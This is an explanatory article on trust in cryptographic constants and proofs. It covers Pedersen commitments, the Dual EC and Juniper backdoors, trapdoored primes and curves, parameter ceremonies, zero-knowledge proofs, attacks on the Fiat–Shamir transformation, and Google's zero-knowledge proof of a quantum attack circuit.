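| r | 9 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

The sender picked r at random, so the commitment gives no information about m, even to a receiver who has unlimited computing power or knows that 9 = 2⁵.

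A sender who knows the 5 can compute the whole table and open the commitment as 3, with r = 4, or as 7, with r = 1. The second opening also passes the check, because 2⁷ × 9 = 13 × 9 = 117, which also leaves 2. The sender can even commit before choosing a message. As *Commitment Schemes* (2010) explains, they can publish g^s for a random s and later open it as any m by revealing r = (s − m)/5 modulo 11.

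For a sender who doesn't know the 5, finding two openings with different messages is as hard as computing the logarithm of h. Given two such openings (m, r) and (m′, r′) of the same commitment, Pedersen recovers the logarithm as (m − m′)/(r′ − r). Here this is (3 − 7)/(1 − 4) = 4/3, which equals 5 modulo 11 because 3 × 5 = 15 leaves 4. Two unrelated square roots of the same number reveal the factors of a Rabin key in much the same way. Binding therefore depends on discrete logarithms being hard and on the sender not already knowing the logarithm of h, as a sender who chose h could.

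No such scheme can be both hiding and binding against unlimited computing power. If the published value reveals nothing about m, it must have valid openings to other messages, and a sender with enough computing power can find them.

Even a commitment that is both hiding and binding in practice may not be enough for an auction. Fischlin warns that a rival might turn a sealed bid of b into a sealed bid of b + 1. In the toy group, the rival multiplies the first bidder's commitment, 2, by g and submits 4. When the first bidder reveals m = 3 and r = 4, the rival reveals m = 4 and r = 4, which passes the check because 16 × 6 = 96 leaves a remainder of 4. The rival wins by one without having known the first bid when submitting the commitment. Fischlin uses trapdoor commitments, which are also useful in zero-knowledge proofs, to design schemes that prevent this.

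### Who can produce, check and deceive

| | Who can produce | Who can check | Who can deceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Anyone | Only the keyholder can read the contents | Any sender, about who they are |
| Signature | Only the keyholder | Anyone | Anyone who steals the trapdoor, by signing as its owner |
| Pedersen commitment | Anyone | Anyone, once the sender reveals m and r | A sender who knows the logarithm of h, by changing the message |

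## Public constants and the secrets they can hide

Pedersen's commitment stops being binding if the sender knows the logarithm of h, so its users have to trust whoever chose h. Many other systems depend on constants that one party picked for everybody, such as a prime, a point on a curve or a lookup table. These can look random and still contain a trapdoor. The usual defence is a nothing-up-my-sleeve number, which comes from a simple public rule to show that nobody chose it for a hidden purpose. This makes cheating harder, but whoever chooses the rule can still have enough freedom to cheat.

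### How Dual EC works

A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random input into a long stream of random-looking numbers. Some become secret keys, while others are sent unencrypted, for example in a web server's first reply to a browser. Someone who sees the unencrypted numbers must not be able to predict the secret ones.

Dual EC is a generator that NIST standardised in 2006. It has two public constants, P and Q, which are points on an elliptic curve such as P-256. The method is easier to follow with powers modulo 23. Let P = 12 and Q = 3. The generator keeps a secret state s, outputs Qˢ, and then replaces s with Pˢ:

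| Step | State s | Output 3ˢ | Next state 12ˢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 18 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 13 |
| 3 | 13 | 9 | 6 |

If the numbers were full size, an outsider who saw the output 18 could not work back to the state 9. But a designer who knows that 12 = 3⁴ modulo 23 can raise 18 to the fourth power and get 4, the next state, because (3⁹)⁴ = (3⁴)⁹ = 12⁹. The designer can then run the generator and get the same next outputs as its owner, 12 and 9.

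On a curve, adding a point to itself s times takes the place of raising a number to the power s, and the results are sP and sQ. The horizontal coordinate of sP becomes the next state. The generator outputs the horizontal coordinate of sQ after dropping its first 16 bits. An attacker who knows the multiplier d for which P = dQ proceeds as follows, according to Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*:

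1. Guess the 16 missing bits, which takes at most 65,536 attempts.
2. Use the curve's equation to find the other coordinate. This gives the point sQ.
3. Multiply the point by d. Since d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, its horizontal coordinate is the next state.
4. Run the generator forward and compare the result with later output to see whether the guess was right.

Someone who doesn't know d would have to compute a discrete logarithm on the curve to find it. A suitable d exists for every choice of P and Q on P-256, so examining the two points cannot show whether anyone knows it.

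### Warnings about P and Q

In October 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop, where Q came from. Johnson replied by email that Q was essentially the public key for some random private key. Anyone who kept that private key could calculate d. He added that a public rule could have produced Q instead, but that the NSA had rejected this idea and that he was not allowed to discuss it publicly.

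Two researchers at Certicom had found the attack by January 2005, and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported it to an American standards committee that year. According to Kelsey, the NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way". NIST added an appendix on how users could generate their own points but recommended against doing so. Only products that used the standard points could get government certification.

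Ferguson and his colleague Dan Shumow announced at a cryptography conference in August 2007 that the algorithm might have a back door. NIST kept the algorithm and told one critic, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers or ever would.

A revision in March 2007 had also made the attack more reliable. Programs may mix extra data, such as the time, into the state before each request. In the 2006 version, an attacker who had recovered sQ could still compute sP, but the generator had often changed s before using it again, so sP was useless. The revised version computes sP at the end of each request and mixes the extra data into the result. The attacker therefore recovers the state and only has to guess the extra data. The change was officially meant to protect earlier numbers if someone stole the state. Bernstein and colleagues describe a simpler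 change that would have done this without helping the attacker.

In September 2013 the New York Times, reporting on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, wrote that internal memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness in Dual EC. NIST then withdrew its recommendation. *A kilobit hidden SNFS discrete logarithm computation* (Fried, Gaudry and colleagues, 2016) quotes the statement in which NIST conceded that nobody had described where the default points came from. That December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default in one of the company's software libraries.

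The back door follows from the mathematics, and researchers have tested it. In 2014 a team that included Bernstein and his co-authors put points with a known d into four software libraries, one of which they first had to repair. Using a 16-processor cluster, they took between a few seconds and about three hours to recover the secrets of web connections. Kelsey's statements and emails show that the NSA supplied the algorithm. Nobody has published d, so the claim that the NSA kept it is an inference, though a strong one. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, said in 2014 that the agency had wanted the generator for its own use and had been happy for others to change the parameters. His account does not explain why certification required the standard points, or why Johnson could not discuss a safer way to choose Q.

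### The Juniper case

Juniper Networks makes routers for virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt traffic between offices. In October 2008 it added Dual EC to the routers' operating system, ScreenOS, using its own point Q instead of NIST's. Juniper later said that using its own Q, together with a second generator that processed Dual EC's output, kept the routers safe.

In *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018) reconstructed the code from dozens of releases and found that the second generator never ran in the default configuration. Two routines shared one loop counter. The Dual EC routine set it to 32, and the loop that should have called the second generator stopped at 31, so that loop never ran. The routers therefore sent out raw Dual EC output. The same release lengthened the random number that a router sends unencrypted from 20 bytes to 32. The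 attack needs about 26 bytes, so it would have been infeasible with the old length.

By the autumn of 2012 someone had got into Juniper's source code and replaced its Q with another point. The only other change required was to a stored test answer. The output looked as random as before, so no test of it could have revealed the substitution. Juniper shipped the altered software until December 2015, when it announced that it had found unauthorised code. Its first fix restored the original Q, and it committed to removing Dual EC only after press coverage of the researchers' results. To confirm the attack, the researchers bought a router, installed a Q whose d they knew, and decrypted VPN connections from recorded traffic.

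The software shows what changed but not whether the intruders knew d for the new point, though they would have had little reason to make the change otherwise. It also does not show how Juniper generated its original Q or whether anybody knew the matching d. In a letter to Senator Ron Wyden, Juniper Networks (2020) blamed a "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit" and wrote that Dual EC had neither caused nor aided the intrusion. That statement is about how the intruders got in, so they could still have exploited Dual EC afterwards.

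Two further claims come from a 2021 Bloomberg report, reproduced on the mailing list BreachExchange, and rest mainly on unnamed sources. Employees said that the Pentagon had tied some contracts to the use of Dual EC. According to two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document, APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, made the 2012 change. If both claims are right, Juniper adopted the generator to satisfy the US government, and hackers linked to the Chinese government then used it as a way in.

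### A prime with a hidden weakness

Even a single prime can contain a trapdoor. The number field sieve, the method used to set factoring records, also computes discrete logarithms modulo a prime p. It starts from two polynomials that have a common root modulo p, and it runs faster when their coefficients are small. For most primes, the best polynomials anyone can find have fairly large coefficients. Daniel Gordon pointed out in 1992 that a designer could choose polynomials with small coefficients first and derive the prime from them.

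For example, a designer might start with the polynomials x² + x + 3 and 7x − 10. The second is zero at x = 10/7. Substituting 10/7 into the first and multiplying by 49 gives 100 + 70 + 147 = 317, which is prime. Both polynomials have the root 92 modulo 317, since 7 × 92 − 10 = 2 × 317 and 92² + 92 + 3 = 27 × 317. The designer publishes 317 and keeps the polynomials secret as the trapdoor.

When a conference panel discussed primes with hidden trapdoors in 1992, most of its members thought an undetectable trapdoor would be difficult to build. Fried and colleagues built one for a 1024-bit prime in 12 core-hours. Their secret is a polynomial of degree 6 with coefficients of at most 11 bits, paired with a linear polynomial whose two coefficients have 51 digits each. Anyone who guesses the first polynomial can quickly test the guess, but there are more than 2⁸⁰ candidates.

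They then used the trapdoor to compute logarithms modulo the prime. The main computation took two months and about 400 core-years, roughly a tenth of the work that another team had just needed for an ordinary prime of only 768 bits. After that, each logarithm took 80 minutes. Many people can use the same prime, so one such computation would expose all of them. In May 2015, more than half of the web servers that used this kind of key exchange chose one of the ten most common 1024-bit groups.

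Fried and colleagues did not find a trapdoored prime in wide use, but their search could detect only badly hidden ones. Several published primes come with no explanation of their origin, and more than 900,000 web servers used one such set in September 2016. Larger primes make trapdoors harder to exploit, and the researchers estimate that a similar one in a 2048-bit prime would take 16 million times as much work. That is probably more than anyone can do for now, but far less than attacking an ordinary 2048-bit prime would take.

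### Constants from simple formulas

The hash function SHA-256 needs eight starting values. Its designers took the first 32 bits after the binary point of the square roots of the first eight primes. The square root of 2 is 1.41421356…, so the first value is 0.41421356… × 2³², rounded down, or 1,779,033,703. Another 64 constants come from cube roots in the same way. A designer cannot alter the digits of √2, so no one could have built a trapdoor into these constants by choosing each number individually.

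Formulas can produce primes too. In *Computation of a 768-bit prime field discrete logarithm*, Diem, Kleinjung and colleagues define a prime p by taking the whole-number part of 2⁷⁶⁶π and adding 62,762, which makes both p and (p − 1)/2 prime. Internet standards have long used primes derived from π, and newer standards use primes derived from e.

But a simple constant can have a weakness that everyone can see. The prime 2⁵¹² − 38,117 is close to a power of 2, so its formula directly gives small polynomials for the sieve. Fried and colleagues found 150 servers that used this prime, and they completed the main computation for it in only 215 minutes on 1,288 processor cores. They also found servers that used 2¹⁰²⁴ − 1,093,337, which has the same flaw but is harder to exploit because it is larger.

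A designer who derives constants from a formula can still choose which formula to use. The older hash function MD5 used sines, and SHA-2 could have done so too. This freedom matters little if a trapdoor requires a very particular number, but it matters more if weak constants are common.

### Hashing a published seed

A designer can instead publish an arbitrary string, the seed, and compute the constant from it with a hash function, so that anyone can repeat the calculation. This prevents the trapdoor in the 1024-bit prime because the hash determines the prime, and the designer can no longer derive it from chosen polynomials. Trying seeds until one produces a prime with the trapdoor would be hopeless, since there are roughly 2⁴²⁰ pairs of polynomials of the kind that Fried and colleagues used, but more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ primes of 1024 bits. Fried and colleagues therefore think that the American signature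 standard should have required designers to publish the seed, rather than making it optional.

Seeds don't protect against a more common weakness. In 1999, after NIST announced its elliptic curves, the cryptographer Michael Scott asked readers of an internet newsgroup to suppose that one curve in a million had a weakness that only the designers knew about. The designers could try about a million seeds, publish one that gave a weak curve, and let everybody confirm that the curve followed from the seed.

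P-256 is one of those curves. Its equation is y² = x³ − 3x + b modulo a fixed prime, and b comes from the hash of a 160-bit seed that begins c49d3608. Jerry Solinas of the NSA supplied the seed, but nobody has publicly established how he got it. Acquaintances recall him saying that he hashed an English sentence, perhaps a joke about deserving a raise, and later forgot the exact words. In 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda and others offered $12,288 for the sentences behind the NIST seeds. Finding the sentence would be good evidence of an innocent origin, but not proof, because Solinas could have tried many sentences.

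The suspicion about P-256 requires one more assumption than the suspicion about Dual EC. Whoever generated Dual EC's Q needed only to remember a number, and the attack uses publicly known mathematics. To sabotage P-256, the NSA would have needed to know in the 1990s of a weak class of curves that outside researchers had not discovered.

### Twenty yes-or-no choices

A rule that seems to leave no choice of constant can also hide a search for a weak one. In *How to manipulate curve standards* (2014), Bernstein, Chou and colleagues take the position of a saboteur who knows a secret weakness and wants the public to accept a weak curve. They argue that how much work the saboteur must do depends on which reasons for choosing a curve the public will accept.

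Suppose that the saboteur derives the curve from a famous constant. They can use π or e, hash it with SHA-256 or SHA-512, start a counter at 0 or 1, and write the most significant byte first or last. Each option is easy to defend. Two options at each of 20 such points give 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, complete procedures. The saboteur runs them all in private and publishes one that leads to a weak curve, with a sensible reason for every step. If one curve in a million is weak, the chances of finding at least one are:

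| Yes-or-no choices | Procedures | Chance of reaching a weak curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 65% |
| 22 | 4,194,304 | 98% |

A choice among eight constants counts as three yes-or-no choices, so the saboteur may need far fewer than 20 decisions. *How to manipulate curve standards* demonstrates the method with curves whose coefficients contain the hexadecimal digits BADA55, a harmless stand-in for the secret weakness. The German Brainpool group's procedure, the most restrictive the paper found in existing standards, would still leave enough freedom to reach a one-in-a-million weakness. Microsoft's proposed rules would leave enough for a one-in-a-hundred-thousand weakness.

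The argument does not show that such a weakness exists. It also requires that only the saboteur can recognise a weak curve quickly, since others would otherwise test for the weakness before accepting the curve. Weak curves must also be common enough to find. If only one in 2¹⁰⁰ were weak, 20 choices would give practically no chance of reaching one.

### Rigid rules

Bernstein's Curve25519, from 2006, leaves far less room for a search. Its prime is 2²⁵⁵ − 19, which makes arithmetic fast, and its equation is y² = x³ + 486,662x² + x. Bernstein stated security and speed requirements for the coefficient of x² and chose the smallest number that met them, 486,662. Cryptographers call such a procedure rigid. It uses no seeds, so a saboteur who follows it cannot try a million of them.

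A saboteur could still try to influence the requirements, and even Bernstein had to make a judgement. Two smaller coefficients, 358,990 and 464,586, met his main conditions. He rejected both because each led to a group size slightly below 2²⁵², which would have raised an awkward question about how software should treat one theoretically possible key. He explained his decision so readers can assess it, but another designer might have kept 358,990. A few choices like this give a saboteur a handful of candidates rather than a million.

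Rigidity protects only against a designer's secret choices. If a new attack works on all curves of a given size, a curve whose design is fully explained is as vulnerable as any other. This kind of concern was behind the browsers' move away from P-256 in December 2026. After the government statements of 2 December, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys. Mozilla attributed its own plans to an advance in cryptanalysis with ordinary computers.

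Neither announcement is evidence that anyone planted P-256's seed. Mozilla now prefers P-384 to both P-256 and Curve25519. P-384 is larger than either, but its seed also comes from the NSA and is equally unexplained, whereas Curve25519 has no seed. Mozilla's preference makes sense if the worry is about size, but not if it is about who chose the constants.

### Randomness from after the rules

Fixing the whole procedure before anyone knows its input also stops a designer from searching. In 2015 Thomas Baignères and colleagues proposed generating a curve from national lottery draws that had not yet taken place. The designers may have had 20 choices, but they had to make them without knowing which curve each combination would produce.

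The procedure has to specify what happens if a draw is cancelled or disputed. If the organisers can find an excuse to discard the result and start again, each restart gives them another curve, and nine restarts raise the chance of finding a one-in-a-million weakness to about one in 100,000. Whoever supplies the last input is more dangerous if they can see all the others first, because they can privately test a million values before choosing one. Arjen Lenstra and Benjamin Wesolowski therefore suggested a deliberately slow calculation as the final step. If it takes longer than the time allowed for submitting inputs, nobody can learn the result early enough to influence it.

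### Joint ceremonies

Some systems need constants built from a secret number τ. Zcash, a digital currency that can hide the amounts people pay, uses them to check that nobody creates money from nothing. Anyone who knew τ could forge coins without detection, though they could not read private payments. In a ceremony, several people build the constants together so that none of them learns τ.

Suppose that the system needs 2 to the power τ and 2 to the power τ², both modulo 23. The participants start with 2 and 2. Each picks a secret t, raises the first number to the power t and the second to the power t², passes on the results and destroys t:

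| Participant | Secret t | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| Bob | 7 | 12 | 2 |
| Carol | 4 | 13 | 9 |

The combined secret is τ = 3 × 7 × 4 = 84, which leaves 7 on division by 11, the order of 2. The final numbers are indeed 2⁷ = 13 and 2⁴⁹ = 2⁴⁹⁻⁴⁴ = 2⁵ = 9. If Alice and Bob pool their secrets, they know only that τ is 21 times Carol's number, and every possible τ corresponds to exactly one value of Carol's number. To find τ, they would have to compute a discrete logarithm, like any outsider. The constants are therefore safe if at least one participant chose a random t and destroyed it. Real ceremonies use groups in which anyone can check that each participant changed the numbers consistently.

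Zcash's first ceremony, in 2016, had six participants, including Edward Snowden, who used a false name. Its next ceremony had 87 contributors in the first stage and about 90 in the second. In 2023 Ethereum, a network for digital money and contracts, held a public ceremony to generate constants used in commitments to large blocks of data. It received 141,416 contributions. Someone who distrusted all the other contributors could take part and rely on their own share alone.

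Nobody can prove that they destroyed a number, and having many participants gives less assurance if most of them use the same software, because predictable secrets from that software could compromise thousands of shares at once. A ceremony also cannot correct a mistake in the design. In 2018 Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the Zcash company, discovered that the design behind the first ceremony had published some unnecessary values that let a forger create coins without knowing τ. The company replaced the system later that year and found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw.

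### The Russian lookup table

The Russian hash function Streebog and the cipher Kuznyechik, which became standards in 2012 and 2015, share a lookup table, called an S-box, that replaces each of the 256 possible bytes with another. An S-box is usually the main part of a cipher that keeps it from being solved with simple equations, so a weakness there could affect the whole design. The designers did not publish their method for choosing the table and later maintained that they had searched random tables for one with good properties.

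Alex Biryukov, Léo Perrin and Aleksei Udovenko found in 2016 that the table has a compact internal structure. In 2019 Perrin found a simpler description. The table maps sets of bytes related by multiplication in a finite field to sets related by addition.

A counting argument shows that this is not a coincidence. There are about 2¹⁶⁸⁴ ways to arrange the 256 byte values. Programmers have written programs of fewer than 100 bytes that print the whole table, and there are fewer than 2⁸⁰⁰ programs that short. The probability that a random table has such a short program is therefore less than 1 in 2⁸⁸⁰. Selecting tables for good properties could not make up for these odds unless the search itself used structured tables.

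The discovery contradicts the designers' account, but it does not show that they planted a back door. Perrin found no attack that uses the structure. The structure also makes the table easier to build in hardware, which is an ordinary reason for choosing it. Outsiders could find the structure because it is present in the table's 256 entries. The same kind of study could not settle the question about Dual EC, because Q looks the same whether its maker kept the private key or threw it away.

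## Zero-knowledge proofs: convincing a checker without revealing the secret

Someone who knows the exponent behind 13 can show that the exponent is odd by revealing it, but then it is no longer secret. A zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Many such proofs rely on commitments. The prover seals all the evidence in advance, then opens only a small part that the verifier picks at random.

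### The three-colouring protocol

The best-known example comes from Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*. A graph is a set of points, some of which are joined in pairs by edges. A three-colouring gives each point one of three colours so that the two ends of every edge differ. Anyone can quickly check a colouring, but nobody knows an efficient way to find one for graphs in general. A prover who knows a colouring can convince a verifier as follows:

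1. The prover shuffles the three colours at random, so that red might become blue everywhere and blue might become green.
2. The prover commits to the colour of each point separately and sends all the commitments.
3. The verifier picks an edge at random.
4. The prover opens the two commitments at its ends, and the verifier checks that the colours differ.

The prover and verifier repeat this many times, with a new shuffle and new commitments in each round. An honest prover always passes. If the graph has no three-colouring, whatever the prover seals has at least one faulty edge. In a graph of 100 edges, the verifier picks a faulty edge at least one time in 100, so a cheating prover survives k rounds with probability at most 0.99ᵏ. This falls below one in a million after 1,375 rounds. A graph of 1,000 edges needs about ten times as many.

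The verifier sees only two different random colours in each round. Because of the shuffling, these can't be pieced together into a colouring.

Three-colouring matters to cryptography because it is NP-complete, so any claim with an efficiently checkable witness can be translated into a claim that a graph has a three-colouring (Barak, 2007, *Lecture 15*). For example, the claim that 6,895,601 has a factor between 1,000 and 2,000 becomes a large graph that has a three-colouring exactly if such a factor exists. Anyone who knows the factor 1,931 can work out the colouring and run the protocol. One-way functions are enough to build the protocol's commitments, according to lecture slides from MIT.

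The protocol is a proof if the commitments bind even a prover with unlimited computing power. With Pedersen's commitments it is only an argument, because a prover who knows the logarithm of h could change the colours after learning which edge the verifier picked.

### The simulator

Cryptographers show that the verifier learns nothing by showing that the verifier could have produced the whole conversation alone. A protocol is zero-knowledge if, for every efficient verifier, including a dishonest one, there is an efficient program that can produce conversations without the witness that no efficient test can distinguish from real ones. This program is called a simulator. The verifier could run it instead of talking to the prover and work out just as much.

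For the colouring protocol, Stinson describes a simulator that treats the verifier as a program it can restart. The simulator guesses which edge the verifier will pick, seals two different random colours at its ends, and seals arbitrary colours at the other points, where the verifier cannot see that they are wrong. If the verifier picks that edge, the simulator opens the two commitments and keeps the round. Otherwise it returns the verifier to the start of the round and tries again. With 100 edges, this takes about 100 attempts per round, or about 137,500 for a conversation of 1,375 rounds.

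A cheating prover cannot use the same trick, because a live verifier remembers failed rounds. A recording of the conversation is not evidence to a third party, who cannot tell whether someone deleted the failed rounds.

The prover could save time by sending the commitments for all 1,375 rounds together and receiving 1,375 edges in reply. But this simulator would then have to guess every edge at once, and it would have almost no chance of succeeding. Goldreich and Kahan solved this with a protocol that uses a constant number of messages. The verifier commits to the edges before seeing any sealed colours, so a simulator can learn the edges, go back to the point before it sent the colours, and seal suitable ones.

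### Schnorr's protocol

Translating a claim into a graph is rarely practical, but Claus Schnorr found a much shorter protocol for discrete logarithms. For example, in the group of powers of 2 modulo 23, a prover whose secret is 7 has the public key 2⁷ = 13.

1. The prover picks a random number, the nonce, here 3, and sends 2³ = 8.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge from 0 to 10, here 5.
3. The prover multiplies the challenge by the secret and adds the nonce. This gives 3 + 5 × 7 = 38, which leaves 5 modulo 11, the order of the group. The prover sends 5.
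4. The verifier checks that 2⁵ equals 8 × 13⁵ modulo 23. Both are 9.

The nonce hides the secret, since every response from 0 to 10 is equally likely. A simulator can produce a valid conversation by picking the challenge and response first, say 4 and 1, and then computing the first message as 2¹ / 13⁴ = 18. The check succeeds because 18 × 13⁴ leaves a remainder of 2. This works for a verifier who picks challenges at random, as the protocol requires, but does not cover a dishonest verifier who lets the challenge depend on the first message. Cryptographers therefore call the property honest-verifier zero knowledge.

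### Extracting the secret by rewinding

In Schnorr's protocol, the verifier checks for evidence that the prover knows the logarithm of 13 to base 2. Showing that the logarithm exists is not enough, because every element of the group has one, whether or not the prover knows it.

Rewinding gives an exact meaning to "knows". To rewind a prover is to return it to an earlier state and send it a different challenge. Suppose someone lets the prover send the first message 8 and records its response to challenge 5. They then return the prover to the moment just after the first message and send challenge 2 instead. The response is now 3 + 2 × 7 = 17, which is 6 modulo 11.

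| First message | Challenge | Response | Equation modulo 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 5 | nonce + 5 × secret = 5 |
| 8 | 2 | 6 | nonce + 2 × secret = 6 |

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the nonce and gives 3 × secret = −1, which is 10 modulo 11. The secret is therefore 7, because 3 × 7 = 21, which is also 10 modulo 11.

A protocol is a proof of knowledge if an efficient program, the extractor, can compute the witness in this way from any prover who convinces the verifier often enough. In the toy group, someone who doesn't know the secret can prepare for one challenge by working backwards, as the simulator does, and will pass one time in 11. Anyone who passes more often must sometimes be able to answer two challenges after the same first message, and those two answers determine the secret. According to slides from the Edinburgh mathematics centre ICMS, the extractor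 needs time proportional to 1/(p − k), where p is the prover's probability of success and k is the success rate possible without the secret. In groups of realistic size, k is negligible.

Lecture notes from Stanford raise the question of why the verifier can't get the secret out of the prover if the extractor can. The verifier has to take part in a live conversation and can send only one challenge for each first message. Running the protocol again doesn't help, because the prover picks a new nonce each time, so two runs give two equations with three unknowns. The extractor is used only to prove a theorem about the prover, and nobody has to run it.

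The protection disappears if a prover uses the same nonce twice. An attacker who can reset a smart card to an earlier state may make it reuse a nonce, and can then solve the equations in the table. Proofs that use rewinding need new arguments for quantum provers, because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state and return to it later. These new arguments do not work for every protocol.

Even a perfect proof of knowledge establishes only the formal statement. Schnorr's protocol shows that someone at the other end can use the logarithm of 13. It does not show that 13 is Alice's key. It also does not show that the person sending the responses knows the secret, since an impostor could forward each challenge to Alice and return her answers.

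### Replacing the verifier with a hash function

A website or blockchain needs proofs that anyone can check later without talking to the prover. In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed that the prover compute the challenge by hashing everything the verifier would have seen so far. For example, if hashing the public key 13 and the first message 8 gives 5, then the challenge is 5. The prover publishes the first message and the response, and anyone can recompute the challenge and check the response against it. If the prover also includes a document in the hash, the proof is a signature on that document.

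The prover now works in private and can discard failed attempts. Someone who doesn't know the secret can prepare for one challenge and keep changing the first message until the hash gives that challenge, which takes about 11 attempts in the toy group. An error of one in a million is too high, because a computer can quickly make a million attempts. For a graph of 100 edges, the colouring protocol needs 8,828 rounds to bring the error down to 2⁻¹²⁸. The prover must also seal the colours for all the rounds before computing the hash. If each round had its own hash, a cheating prover could redo only the rounds that failed.

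Leaving the claim out of the hash is a common mistake. Suppose the prover hashes only the first message. A forger picks 8 as that message, obtains the challenge 5, chooses the response 1, and then solves for a public key that makes the check succeed. That key is 16, since 8 × 16⁵ leaves 2. With full-size numbers, the forger could choose the first message without knowing its logarithm and end up with a valid proof of knowledge for a key whose logarithm they don't know. Other omissions can be just as harmful. In October 2023 the maintainers of gnark, a software library for such proofs, issued a critical security advisory because its code computed one challenge before hashing all the values the challenge should have covered.

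### How to prove a false statement

The Fiat–Shamir transformation is provably sound for a wide range of protocols if the hash function behaves like a random function. But real hash functions are short public programs, and in 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov used this fact to make a practical system accept proofs of false statements.

The system rests on the GKR protocol, named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, in which a prover shows that a large computation gives a particular result. Arnon and Yogev (2025), in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, explain the idea with a simpler protocol. The prover publishes a short digest of a program C and claims to know a private input w for which C returns y. They then proceed as follows:

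1. The prover sends a commitment to w.
2. The verifier replies with a random string ρ.
3. The prover reveals C and w.
4. The verifier checks them against the digest and the commitment, and accepts if C returns either y or ρ.

Accepting ρ looks odd but harmless when the prover has to fix C and w before ρ exists. After the Fiat–Shamir transformation, however, ρ is a hash of the digest, the claim and the commitment. A cheating prover can write a program C that receives its own digest as part of its input, computes this hash and returns it. The output then equals ρ, so the verifier accepts the false claim that C returns y.

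The GKR protocol has no such deliberate loophole, but its verifier tests the claimed output at a random point. A program that can compute the hash can predict this point and make a false output pass the test there. The attack also works with useful programs. For any program and any desired output, the three researchers could write another program that computes the same function and comes with a proof of that output that the verifier accepts, even if the output is false.

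Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025) described the result as a glaring security issue for blockchains. Bruce Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, found it exciting in theory but expected no practical attacks, because the situations involved are still highly contrived. The cryptographer Matthew Green's larger worry, in *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025), is that idealised models of hash functions can create confidence in schemes that are completely insecure in practice.

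This attack fails if the verifier chose the program and knows that it doesn't compute the hash. But on a blockchain where anyone can submit a program, the attacker may choose it. Checking which function it computes is then not enough, because the altered program computes the same function as the honest one.

One remedy would be to allow only programs that are too simple to compute the hash. Arnon and Yogev consider this impractical, because hash functions are designed to be simple and the proof systems are meant to handle large computations. They propose adding a puzzle that takes a long time to solve but little time to check. The prover hashes the first message to get a puzzle, solves it, and includes the solution in the hash that gives the challenge. To predict the challenge, C would have to solve the puzzle, which is designed to require more computation than C can perform. The cheating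 prover can't solve the puzzle separately and supply the answer as part of w, because changing w changes the commitment and therefore the puzzle.

This requires the prover to do more work on the puzzle than the size of the program being proved. The security proof covers only three-message protocols and still treats the hash as random, although it lets C query the hash too. It does not rule out an attack that exploits the inner workings of a particular hash function.

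### Proving what a hidden neural network computed

The same methods apply to machine learning. A company that charges for answers from a large model might secretly run a cheaper one. The company can rule this out by publishing a commitment to the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, and then proving for each answer that the committed weights produced it from the customer's question. The customer can check the proof without seeing the weights or running the model.

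The company does most of the extra work, because it has to turn every step of the calculation into equations that a verifier can test. Matrix multiplication, which takes up most of a neural network's time, is the easier part, because checking a product takes less work than computing it. To check that AB = C for matrices with n rows and n columns, one can pick a random vector r and compare A(Br) with Cr. This takes about 3n² multiplications instead of n³, or about 1,365 times fewer when n is 4,096. Rounding and exponentials are harder to express as equations, so they take more work to prove.

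Such a proof shows that particular weights produced a particular answer, but not that the answer is correct or that the model is safe. Claims that depend on human judgement need a different kind of protocol. If the company tested one model and committed to another, every proof would still be valid.

### Google's hidden quantum circuit

On 31 March 2026 Google announced that it had found a way to break elliptic-curve cryptography using a quantum computer with fewer computing resources than earlier methods needed, and that it would not publish the method. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, explain that they consulted the US government and released a zero-knowledge proof instead of the method. They wanted people to know how close the threat was without giving attackers instructions.

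The attack concerns secp256k1, the curve that protects Bitcoin and Ethereum. Its main cost comes from adding points on the curve, a step that Shor's algorithm repeats many times. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, prove that they have circuits for this step within certain limits. The limits count error-corrected quantum bits (qubits) and Toffoli gates, an operation that is expensive on quantum hardware. The full attack needs 28 such additions, with another 196,608 gates for each and 16 more qubits overall:

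| Circuit | Qubits, one addition | Toffoli gates, one addition | Qubits, full attack | Toffoli gates, full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million | 1,191 | 81 million |
| Fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million | 1,441 | 64 million |

Google rounds these totals up to 1,200 qubits with 90 million gates, and 1,450 qubits with 70 million gates.

To produce the proof, the researchers wrote an ordinary program that takes the secret circuit as input. The program publishes a hash of the circuit as a commitment, derives 9,024 test inputs from the circuit's bytes, simulates the circuit on each input, and counts the gates. It can run these simulations because the circuits use only operations that an ordinary computer can simulate efficiently. The program finishes without an error only if every answer is correct and the counts are within the limits. Software called SP1 then proves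 that the program finished without an error. SP1 divides the run of several billion instructions into pieces of about four million, proves each piece, and combines the results into one short proof.

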